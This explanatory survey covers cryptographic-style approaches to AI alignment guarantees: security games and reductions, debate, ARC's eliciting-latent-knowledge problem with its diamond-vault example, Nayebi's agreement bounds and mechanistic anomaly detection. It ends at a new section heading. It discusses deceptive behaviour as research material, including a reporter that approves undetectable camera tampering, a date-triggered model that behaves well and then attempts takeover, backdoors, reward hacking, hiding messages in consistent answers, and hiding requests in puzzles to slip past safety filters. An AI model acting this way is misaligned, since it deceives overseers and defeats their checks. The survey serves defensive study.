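# Proposals to state alignment guarantees through adversary models and reductions

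## What a cryptographic guarantee consists of

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Most alignment research is empirical. People train a model, test it, and change the training if the results are bad. A smaller body of work borrows its form from cryptography, the study of keeping systems secure against attackers. Cryptographers specify exactly what an attacker may do, then prove that every attacker within those limits fails, provided that a named assumption holds. Researchers have sought guarantees of this form for AI since at least 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A typical aim is to show that an overseer will almost never accept a false answer, however cleverly an AI system argues for it.

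### The parts

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in the MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, describe five steps: defining the task, modeling the adversary, defining what counts as a secure solution, building one, and proving it secure if some assumption holds.

Security is usually defined by a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger runs the scheme honestly. The adversary, which can be any algorithm within stated limits, receives whatever the rules allow and then tries to do something forbidden, such as logging in as somebody else. The scheme is secure if no permitted adversary succeeds with more than negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the keys) grows, it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other polynomial in n.

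The adversary model is the part of the rules that describes the attacker. In the 2025 talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan asks what access the adversary has, what her goals are and how her success is measured. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which a textbook from Oregon State University paraphrases, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the keys. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so most results limit the attacker to polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

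Most often, the assumption is that some mathematical problem is hard. The standard example is a one-way function F, which a computer can evaluate in polynomial time but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert with more than negligible probability. To invert F is to take an output y = F(x), for an x chosen at random, and find any input that F sends to y. Raising a number g to the power x modulo a large prime p is a candidate. This is quick to compute, and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover x from the result. Other assumptions concern people or machines, for instance that fewer than a third of the participants collude, or that a secure chip does not leak the secret data it stores.

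A reduction connects the hardness assumption to the security game by turning any attacker that wins the game into a solver for the hard problem. If the problem is hard, no such attacker can exist. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois Chicago contrast this approach with the older cycle of designing a scheme, watching it break and patching it.

### A password check, worked through

A login system shows all of this on a small scale. *Identification Protocols*, a set of course notes from the University of Namur, begins with a server that stores each user's password and compares it with whatever the user types. The attacker then gets a copy of the server's files, reads the password, sends it to the server and wins with probability 1.

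The repair is to store H(pw) instead of the password pw, where H is a one-way function. The game now runs as follows:

1. The challenger picks a password pw at random from a large set and computes v = H(pw).
2. The challenger gives v to the adversary. This step stands for the theft of the server's files.
3. The adversary sends back a string pw\*.
4. The adversary wins if H(pw\*) = v, because the server would then let it in.

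The theorem is that if H is one-way on passwords picked in this manner, no polynomial-time adversary wins with more than negligible probability. If some program A won one time in ten, a second program B could use A to invert H. B receives y = H(x) for a random x that it is not given, passes y to A as though y had come from the stolen file, and outputs A's answer. A stolen entry is just the hash of a random password, so A's input has exactly the same distribution as in the real game, and A still wins one time in ten. Whenever A wins, its answer is a string that hashes to y. B therefore inverts H one time in ten and takes hardly longer than A. Since H is one-way, no such B exists, and so neither does A.

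The proof treats the adversary A as a black box, so it applies equally to attacks that nobody has invented yet. No amount of testing can provide that assurance. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call the result a win-win because either the scheme is secure or somebody has learned how to solve a problem that experts believed to be hard.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem assumes that passwords are random. UNamur asks for passwords from a set of about 2^80 possibilities, but people do not choose passwords that way. Boneh, in *ID protocols*, reports that a dictionary of 360 million words covers about a quarter of users' passwords, and off-the-shelf tools can run through it in a few seconds. After the 2012 theft of some six million hashed passwords from LinkedIn, exhaustive search recovered 90% of them in six days. The theorem was still true, but its premise that H is hard to invert on the passwords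 in the file was false.

A guarantee can also fail because the attacker does something that the game left out. The attacker in the game above sees only the server's files. An eavesdropper on a single login hears the password, and Boneh calls the protocol "clearly insecure" against that attacker. One-time passwords, which change at every login, stop the eavesdropper but not a fake cash machine that collects a fresh password from a customer and uses it later at the real bank. A server can defeat the fake machine by sending a new random message each time for the user's device to sign, and this scheme also has a security proof. But that proof assumes that the attacker has no contact with the user during the break-in, so it doesn't cover an attacker who relays messages live between user and server.

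Something similar happened with WPA2, the protocol that secures Wi-Fi networks. Its specification runs to more than three thousand pages. The KRACK attacks on it were published in 2017, and *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presented the first model of the protocol detailed enough to detect them. A proof in a coarser model could have been correct and still missed the attacks.

### Provers, verifiers and oracles

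A prover makes a claim and may be lying, and a verifier, who is honest but weak, decides whether to accept it. In a login, the user is the prover and the server is the verifier. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, whatever it does, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. A useful login needs both properties, because a server could be sound just by rejecting everyone, or complete just by admitting everyone.

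The arrangement is useful because checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. A verifier who cannot factor a large number can still multiply together the factors that a prover supplies. In an interactive proof, introduced in 1985, the verifier can also question the prover, typically at random, and so catch lies about claims that have no such short certificate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that this closely resembles a human (the verifier) supervising a capable AI model (the prover). Some of their protocols are sound even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power (statistical soundness), while others are sound only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time (computational soundness).

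Classical theorems about interactive proofs concern computations that somebody can write out in full, but much of what people ask AI to do can't be written out this way. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is right depends on human judgment, which nobody has as a program. So they treat human judgment as an oracle, a function that one can query but not inspect. A protocol's efficiency then depends partly on how many questions the verifier asks the oracle, and a good protocol lets a person read a few passages instead of the whole contract. Chiesa (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, counts physical experiments and the web as possible oracles too. Treating human judgment as an oracle is an idealisation, because real judges make mistakes.

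These terms also help separate worst-case from average-case claims. A worst-case guarantee holds for every allowed input or model, while an average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution. The password theorem is worst-case about adversaries, since it covers every permitted program, and average-case about passwords, since it concerns a random one. Most evidence about AI models is average-case. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give the example of a model that has 99% accuracy on a benchmark and produces a diagnosis from one patient's file. The benchmark score does not establish whether that diagnosis is correct. Their course covers "self-proving" models, which output an answer and then try to convince a verifier that it is correct. Completeness is average-case, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers, but soundness holds for every input.

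### The same parts in alignment

In alignment several different things can take the adversary's role, and the choice determines what a guarantee would mean.

| Adversary | What it controls | What the guarantee protects | What counts as a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI arguing for an answer | Its messages to the overseer | A correct answer | The overseer accepts a false answer |
| The trained model | Its reports about what it has worked out | A true report | The report contradicts what the model has worked out |
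| The process that selected the weights | How the model behaves on inputs that training never covered | Good behaviour after deployment | The model passes every check and later misbehaves |
| Whatever chooses the inputs | Prompts and situations | A bounded rate of catastrophe | Catastrophes exceed the bound |

An AI arguing for an answer is the closest to the textbook prover, but it differs in two ways. The first helps the overseer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on the verifier's control over the model's execution, which lets the verifier rewind the model to an earlier point in the conversation, as nobody could do with a person. The second makes the overseer's task harder. A client who pays a server to run a program knows which program it wanted, whereas training only searches for one. As Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan point out, checking that a company ran its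 training code as stated would not show that the resulting model is accurate or aligned.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a true report from a model that knows more than its overseer. The overseer cannot check such a report against the facts, so soundness has to come from some other source.

A training process can be treated as an adversary, even though gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) has no intentions, because we don't know what kind of model it will produce. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers a model that behaves well in training because it is being trained, and badly once it finds clues that training is over. From outside, such a model resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden change that an attacker makes so that the model misbehaves on a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability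 and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a game between an attacker and a defender. Setting the attacker's limits is difficult because an attacker with no limits always wins, while any particular limit may, as the Alignment Research Center concedes, be unrealistic as a description of training.

Inputs that cause unsafe behavior don't have to come from an attacker either. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, lists both a shift in the kind of inputs a model receives and a worst-case prompt from an attacker as ways a model that did well in training can still act unsafely. An average-case bound on catastrophe covers the shift only if the stated distribution matches the inputs the model will receive. A bound that covers the attacker's prompt has to hold for every input.

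The hardness assumption translates least well. Some oversight protocols rest on one. Chiesa assumes only that nobody can find two inputs with the same output under certain hash functions, and proves a result for oracles that sign each of their answers. Other protocols rest on claims about trained models or human judges. Debate requires one of the two AI systems to be truthful, which Chen and colleagues doubt is realistic. The proof relies on such a claim as the password proof relied on "H is one-way", but the claim lacks a long record of experts trying and failing to break it.

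### Why people wanted the template

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, came to AI with alignment in mind. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says that the usual definition, alignment with human values, tells her little, "since human values seem to be a moving target." Her case for trying anyway rests partly on precedent. The abstract of her talk in MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025) credits cryptography with making platforms trustworthy even when worst-case adversaries control them. She also sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government launched.

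Irving, now chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, made the case from the alignment side in an October 2025 keynote, which Lau wrote up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a solution has to work even under worst-case behaviour. In "Basinland", training that starts near a good result tends to settle into it, and the work is closer to ordinary engineering. Irving does not claim to know which world we are in. He notes that public-key cryptography grew from a small number of ideas, and that alignment has so far received only a few thousand person-years of work, so an idea of that kind may still be undiscovered.

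Part of the appeal of a cryptographic approach is that it can yield proofs that something cannot work. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* calls for such proofs so that researchers can concentrate on approaches that have a chance. Goldwasser and several co-authors have already proved one such result about the filters that companies place around a language model to catch harmful requests. If the filter has less computing power than the model, a user can hide a request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. After such a result, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan advise weakening the definition of security, weakening the adversary, or looking for a new kind of assumption.

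A cryptographic guarantee also states its assumptions explicitly. The short essay *A perspective on AI safety* observes that defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) often look convincing until someone designs an attack for them. It proposes writing down the regularities that experimenters have found in large models as assumptions and deriving defences from them. Testers can then attack the assumptions directly, and when a defence breaks, it is easier to tell whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in an assumption about models.

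An explicitly stated assumption can still be a bad one. In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) warned cryptographers that a security proof is only as good as its assumptions, and that new assumptions were multiplying that readers could hardly separate from the schemes using them. They wanted assumptions that make sense independently of the scheme. "This training method produces truthful debaters" would do badly by that standard, because it refers to the method whose safety is in question.

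Alignment also lacks an earlier part of the recipe, a precise definition of a good system. Naor wrote in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that such a definition exists for many cryptographic tasks and that it includes what the attack is. In his 2025 talk, Vaikuntanathan went through the cryptographers' results on alignment and remarked that they were all attacks and that nobody yet had a definition of alignment for a scheme to satisfy.

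## Stating the alignment goal for the worst case

Two lines of work try to supply part of the missing definition. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks for a training method that works whatever kind of model it produces. His version resembles a security game with an informal winning condition. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how much people and AI systems must tell each other before they agree about what is good. His version is fully mathematical, but it measures agreement, which is not quite the same as alignment.

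### A method that works for every model

Training scores a model on its outputs, so two models that behave alike on the training data get the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere. Nobody can reliably predict which of them gradient descent will find, so Christiano assumes it will find the worst one. By his standard, a training method succeeds only if it avoids serious failure for every plausible way a model might work internally, and for every model that fits the training signal equally well.

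Stating the alignment goal for the worst case treats the training process as the adversary. It also lets researchers make progress without a powerful AI system to study. In *My research methodology*, Christiano points out that a method meant for the worst case has to work even in simple or extreme toy cases, so he can spend much of his time on those. He guesses that he has a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of "egregious misalignment". If the search fails, he expects it to turn up simple situations in which such misalignment looks inevitable.

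The method also has to be practical, because otherwise building nothing would meet the goal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, allow it only a little more computation than training the same system without the safeguard. They focus on the worst case because a method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning and little time to replace it. Other researchers dispute that this is a good reason to start with the worst case.

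### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a method must guarantee depends on whether people can correct mistakes. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain matters. This definition excludes situations where an AI system could quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

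The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give a semi-formal version of Christiano's division. A model receives a stream of inputs and acts on each one. Its developers keep retraining it on all data older than a fixed delay, perhaps one to three months. A separate parameter limits how much harm any one action can do. If the model takes 10,000 actions during the delay and each can cost at most a dollar, then a fault that retraining removes as soon as the data arrive will have cost at most $10,000.

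In this low-stakes setting, the remaining problem is outer alignment, which means finding a training objective that rewards what people want. Unfamiliar inputs matter less because they soon become training data. This reasoning fails when the stakes are high. A low error rate is then not enough, because a single action may do irreversible harm, for instance by disabling the retraining. The notes mention two approaches for that case. One is to train the model on descriptions of situations in which it would fail, even when nobody can construct the situations themselves. The other is to build a detector for catastrophes. Both require a usable test of what counts as a catastrophe.

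Retraining also fixes only the faults people can see. Even at low stakes, a model can do badly in a way that looks good to every grader. ARC's best-known problem, eliciting latent knowledge, addresses this kind of failure.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and his co-authors imagine the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has more sensors and machinery than a person could operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through possible actions and carries out those whose predicted footage looks good to people.

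Some plans produce good footage by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor must account for this tampering to predict the footage correctly. So the information is somewhere inside the model, and the problem is to get it out.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output on the same network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly on harder ones.

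To see how this can fail, suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows recording which depend on which, and one can compute from it how likely each variable is to take each value. The two nets have different nodes. The predictor's might record what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single node for where the diamond is. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

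- The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the human's. It runs through the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports the location in the human's terms.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
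|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after an undetectable camera hack | The diamond is safe | No | Yes |

The training set contains only cases like those in the first two rows, where people know the answer. Both reporters answer all of these cases correctly, so they have identical loss (the error that training minimises). Adding cases like the third row would give the human simulator the lower loss, because a person would label them "yes". If training produces the simulator, the reporter will approve any tampering good enough to fool a viewer, and the search for good-looking plans can select plans that involve it.

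Christiano and colleagues accept that no real model will be a tidy Bayes net. But they argue that a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and a worst-case method must still succeed if it does. They add that a messier predictor would probably make honest reporting harder.

### Builder and breaker

ARC develops such arguments as a game between two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a case in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then describes the reporter that training ought to find in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is implausible or inconsistent, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

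After the vault's first reporter fails, the builder proposes having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gives wrong answers in training and does worse than the direct translator.

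The breaker answers with a better simulator that reasons in human terms but checks all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor understands the trick, so it scores as well as the direct translator. It still fails after training, when the vault's AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach the operator new science. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process that also has to explain it to people. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold could take much less compute than training one that can explain why they fold that way. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might then take more compute than is available.

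Since better data did not rule out the simulator, the builder tries penalising complexity. This seems to favour honesty, because a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fields, and the translator has to get from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects, the dictionary keeps growing while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

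In a subtler proposal, the builder penalises reporters that read late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor must compute the theft before it can compute the final footage, so an honest reporter can stop reading before the simulator, which needs the footage. The breaker describes a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if the rigging holds. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that no viewer will ever believe one happened. A reporter that answers as soon as the computation establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore stop earlier than the honest one.

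Penalizing computing time might work, because the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to make its own. Christiano and colleagues have a counterexample for training sets on which human-style inference is easy, but they could not rule out that the penalty would work with a carefully chosen harder set, so they left the idea open.

### The 2022 prize

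In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for new strategies. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to deal with every counterexample listed so far, including any that ARC added in the comments during the contest. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first batch, and $70,000 for eight of them. *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

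A prize meant that an entry had survived ARC's old counterexamples, not that ARC considered the problem solved. ARC published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

One prize-winning family of proposals rewarded the reporter for giving answers that a second AI system finds useful, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state, because true answers should carry more usable information than guesses about what people believe. But a dishonest reporter can choose its answers about facts that people can't check so that they encode whatever the second system needs. ARC considered this trick essentially always available, so entries that it defeated earned only an honourable mention. The prizes went to entries that made the trick harder, for instance by requiring the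 reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. To get around those, the reporter has to hide its message in a consistent story about the scene, using details that the footage leaves open. ARC could imagine cases in which a reporter does this efficiently, but regarded that as a substantive extra assumption.

Another winning entry required the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of thefts, a screen showing a fake picture might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. At that point the human simulator's answer flips, although almost nothing has changed in the room, while the direct translator's stays the same. Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one for this entry was the change in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample was a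 predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes what it describes.

One family of entries, which received only honourable mentions, tried to recognise a human simulator by how easily it could be adapted to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator could be scrambled with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the rewritten forms of two equally long programs that compute the same function. The scrambled simulator would be useless for any other task, and it might still be simpler than an honest translator. ARC added that weaker scrambling would defeat the actual entries.

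### What it means for the model to know

A computer can check whether the adversary has won the password game by testing whether H(pw\*) = v, but people have to judge whether the breaker has won the vault game. Christiano and colleagues ask the breaker to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it can predict how people would answer clarifying questions about the words. The evidence that it knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while denying that the event happened.

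These tests are reasonable for a stolen diamond, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to such clear cases, but the tests don't give a definition that a proof could use. A network can predict footage correctly without containing anything that corresponds neatly to the belief "the camera was hacked", and they worry most about messy mismatches like this. "Plausible" is also informal, and it limits the adversary because it determines which stories the breaker may tell. Christiano and colleagues compare their looseness to that of a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect that someone could formalise it. Nobody has formalised this game, though, so surviving it is weaker than a proof and means only that a strategy has withstood some ingenious people for a while. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, keeps the vault example but looks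 for predictions that arise for an unusual reason.

### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi's formulation has no undefined terms of this sort. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation that has to end in agreement, and Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives the later published version. It calls the goal ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement:

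- M is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Objective j is a function f_j that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of agents, counting people and AI systems together.
- ε is the largest gap that may remain between two agents' expected scores.
- δ is the probability with which a larger gap may remain.

The results also involve D, the number of states that matter for an objective, and the prior distance ν, which measures how far apart two agents' beliefs are before they talk. If one agent gives a coin a 50% chance of heads and another gives it 55%, ν is 0.05 for heads plus 0.05 for tails, or 0.1.

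Each agent starts with its own beliefs and some private information. The agents exchange messages, such as ratings or safety flags, and update by the rules of probability. They have succeeded when, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr( |E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

where E_i[f_j] is the score that agent i expects, given everything it has learned.

Nayebi's most general result is that some objectives and starting beliefs require at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits of communication, whatever protocol the agents use and however much computing power they have. The core of the 2025 proof is a bound for two agents, and a simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose that a person knows the correct score, which could equally well be any of a great many evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and an AI system does not. After t bits, the system can hold at most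 2^t different estimates. Each is within ε of the truth on a stretch of length at most 2ε, so together they cover at most 2^t × 2ε of the range. To succeed with probability 1 − δ they must cover that share of it, which gives

t ≥ log₂((1 − δ) / 2ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is log₂ 47.5, or about 5.6 bits. Ten agents form 45 pairs. Summing over the pairs and over 100 objectives, as the proof does, gives about 25,000 bits, or three kilobytes. If only one party has private information, as in this example, a single broadcast could inform everybody and the total would be smaller. The bound is impractically large only when M is enormous. If every state needs its own objective, and a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, M is 2^100, or about 10^30. Nayebi concludes that nobody can align AI to "all human values" and that developers should choose a short list. The theorem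 supports this if human values really are that numerous and unrelated, but it does not show that they are. Values that follow from a few principles would need far fewer bits.

A stronger bound, of order M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, depends on the number of states, D. It assumes that each bit of a message shifts the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor, and that the agents' private information links every two states by exactly one chain. It also assumes that the agents reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular set of equations before they discuss the objective, so it does not cover protocols that skip this step. With twenty yes-or-no facts, D is about a million. If ν is 0.1, the Dν term raises the sum in brackets from about 7 to about 105,000, which makes the bound some 16,000 times larger.

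Nayebi proves a bound that grows like e^D for agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. The construction confines their disagreement to a very rare event. If two agents' beliefs differ by only ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to notice, and Nayebi sets ν near e^(−D). With D = 50, that is roughly 5 × 10^21 samples. From this Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route nobody intended, is inevitable in large state spaces. But the theorem shows only that one family of sampling protocols will miss some rare states. Harm follows only if those states matter and the system ends up in them.

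Nayebi shows that agreement is possible in principle by giving a procedure that ideal agents can complete in on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For realistic agents, the corresponding upper bound is too large to be useful, at about 10^(10^13) basic operations even for two agents who already share a prior, with one objective and very loose tolerances. This bound applies to only one procedure, and a better one might need far fewer operations.

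In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said the principle behind this work is to avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for perfectly rational, cooperative agents. The agents are ideal, but each lower bound also rests on the hardest objectives and starting beliefs that could be found. A real task may have structure that lets agents reach agreement efficiently, and Nayebi recommends looking for it.

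The vault example shows that the definition guarantees neither honesty nor accuracy. Nayebi's procedure requires every agent to announce the score it really expects, so it presupposes the honest reporter that ARC is trying to obtain. The lower bounds hold without honesty, but they don't offer a way to get it. A person and an AI system can also fully satisfy the definition while sharing a mistaken belief about the diamond.

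The definition also handles catastrophe badly, because it compares averages. Suppose an objective scores 0 for a catastrophe and 1 for anything else. An agent who puts the risk at 0.1% and another who puts it at 0.9% agree to within ε = 0.01, though one expects nine times as many disasters. A δ of 0.05 also permits any amount of disagreement in one case out of twenty, which may be the case that matters. Shrinking ε from 0.01 to one in a million adds only about 13 bits per pair and objective in the general bound, but finding the rare states by sampling is much harder. Nayebi therefore proposes concentrating on the "safety-critical slices" of the state space and giving each its own ε and δ. Someone still has to identify those slices, because the mathematics treats them as given.

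## Mechanistic anomaly detection as a formal problem

In the vault example, we cannot distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator by checking answers on trusted data. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead examines how a model reaches a prediction. On trusted data, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it predicts that there is a diamond in the vault. If it predicts the same picture for a different reason on a new input, the detector should raise an alarm, even if nobody can tell what is wrong. Formalizing this requires a definition of "reason". ARC proposes basing the definition on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a system by presuming independence wherever nobody has shown a dependence.

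### Estimates that later arguments can revise

If two events have known probabilities and no apparent connection, the natural guess for the probability that both happen is the product of those probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) applies the same rule to averages, estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] until somebody points out a link between X and Y.

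Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. A number x near 10,000 is prime with probability about 0.11, so treating x and x + 2 as independent gives a probability of about 0.012 that both are prime. The same reasoning gives the same probability for x and x + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong and has to be revised once someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

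A small circuit in the same paper shows the effect of a revision. The circuit has three input bits, so there are eight equally likely inputs. Two of its gates, A and B, each output 1 on three of the eight, and the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If A and B were independent, the chance of this would be 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But A and B share an input and tend to output 1 together. An argument that includes this correlation can replace the presumed 9/64 chance that both output 1 with the true chance, 2/8. The estimate then becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, or 25%, which is correct.

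A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess. It always gives a number, which later arguments can overturn, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a complete proof. ARC accepts this weaker standard because it doesn't expect anyone to prove much about a large network. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six, and their best attempt often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. They had little earlier work to build on, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also found few earlier attempts to formalise the rules of heuristic arguments.

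Even a good estimator would lack soundness in the cryptographic sense. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A valid proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed. Christiano and colleagues compare heuristic estimators to interactive proofs "with very weak guarantees".

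### From an explanation to an alarm

In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center set out a way to use heuristic arguments on the vault problem:

1. Collect trusted data, in which people are confident that the diamond is safe whenever it looks safe.
2. Explain, in terms of the model's weights and its inputs, why it so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on those data.
3. Take a new input on which the model makes the same prediction.
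4. Raise an alarm if some explanation that covers the trusted data does not cover the new input.

Step 2 needs an explanation of how the computation works, so it isn't enough to say that the model learned to match real footage. A suitable explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but this explanation no longer applies because the atoms did not stay in place.

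Step 4 allows for slightly contaminated trusted data. Suppose three mechanisms produce the safe-looking picture. In 80% of trusted cases no thief comes, in 19.95% a lock stops the thief, and in 0.05% somebody has tampered with the camera. The detector isn't told which mechanism is bad. Its designers assume only that bad mechanisms account for less than 0.1% of the trusted cases, so it considers every set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 99.9%. Such a set can leave out the tampering but neither of the other two. The detector therefore flags a new case of tampering but not a new case in which the lock stops the thief. This works only if leaving out a mechanism removes it everywhere. If the detector could leave out single cases, it could leave out any new input and would flag everything.

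ARC also states the problem without the diamond example. Let f be a number computed from the model's output, D the trusted data and x\* a new input. The problem is to determine how much of the difference between f(x\*) and the average of f on D comes from the mechanisms that make f vary within D. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which checks whether x\* itself is unusual, this version checks whether the model processes x\* unusually, so it can pass a strange input and flag an innocuous one.

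In a 2023 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Mark Xu of ARC explained how mechanistic anomaly detection should catch deceptive alignment. Filan imagined an AI system that checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. In Xu's version, its developers train it only up to day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always finds that it is before day 50. On day 50 that is no longer true, so the detector raises an alarm even if nobody can tell what the system is about to do.

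By the same rule, a system trained before 2024 could set off the alarm on New Year's Day. Xu considers this tolerable as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. A mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted samples probably occurs about once in a million cases, and people can inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. This reasoning holds for one mechanism at a time, but ARC's 2022 proposal describes a behaviour with a billion equally important mechanisms. After a million samples, about 99.9% of new cases would still use an unseen mechanism.

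### Three challenges

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes three challenges: formalising heuristic arguments as a definition of "explanation", finding explanations specific enough to separate a real scene from a faked one, and checking whether a given explanation covers a particular instance of a behaviour. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. It called the second the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple story about why it should be feasible.

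Given a formal definition, finding an explanation becomes a search problem, and developers could run the search while they train the model. ARC conjectured that this would take no more computation than finding and running the model itself. Explanations can be larger than models, so size alone does not justify this hope. In the game of life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that fit into about 200 bits, yet explaining a regularity on the grid may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can make two distant sensors fire in sequence. Gliders explain such a correlation only if they often arise by chance, in which case a search through random grids should find one about as quickly as the simulation produces one.

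If this conjecture fails, there may be no efficient test that separates good plans from tampering, even when training supplies perfect labels. In an important sense, the model would then not know that it was tampering, so there would be no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC had neither a strong argument nor a compelling counterexample for either the finding problem or the distinguishing problem.

### Safe distillation

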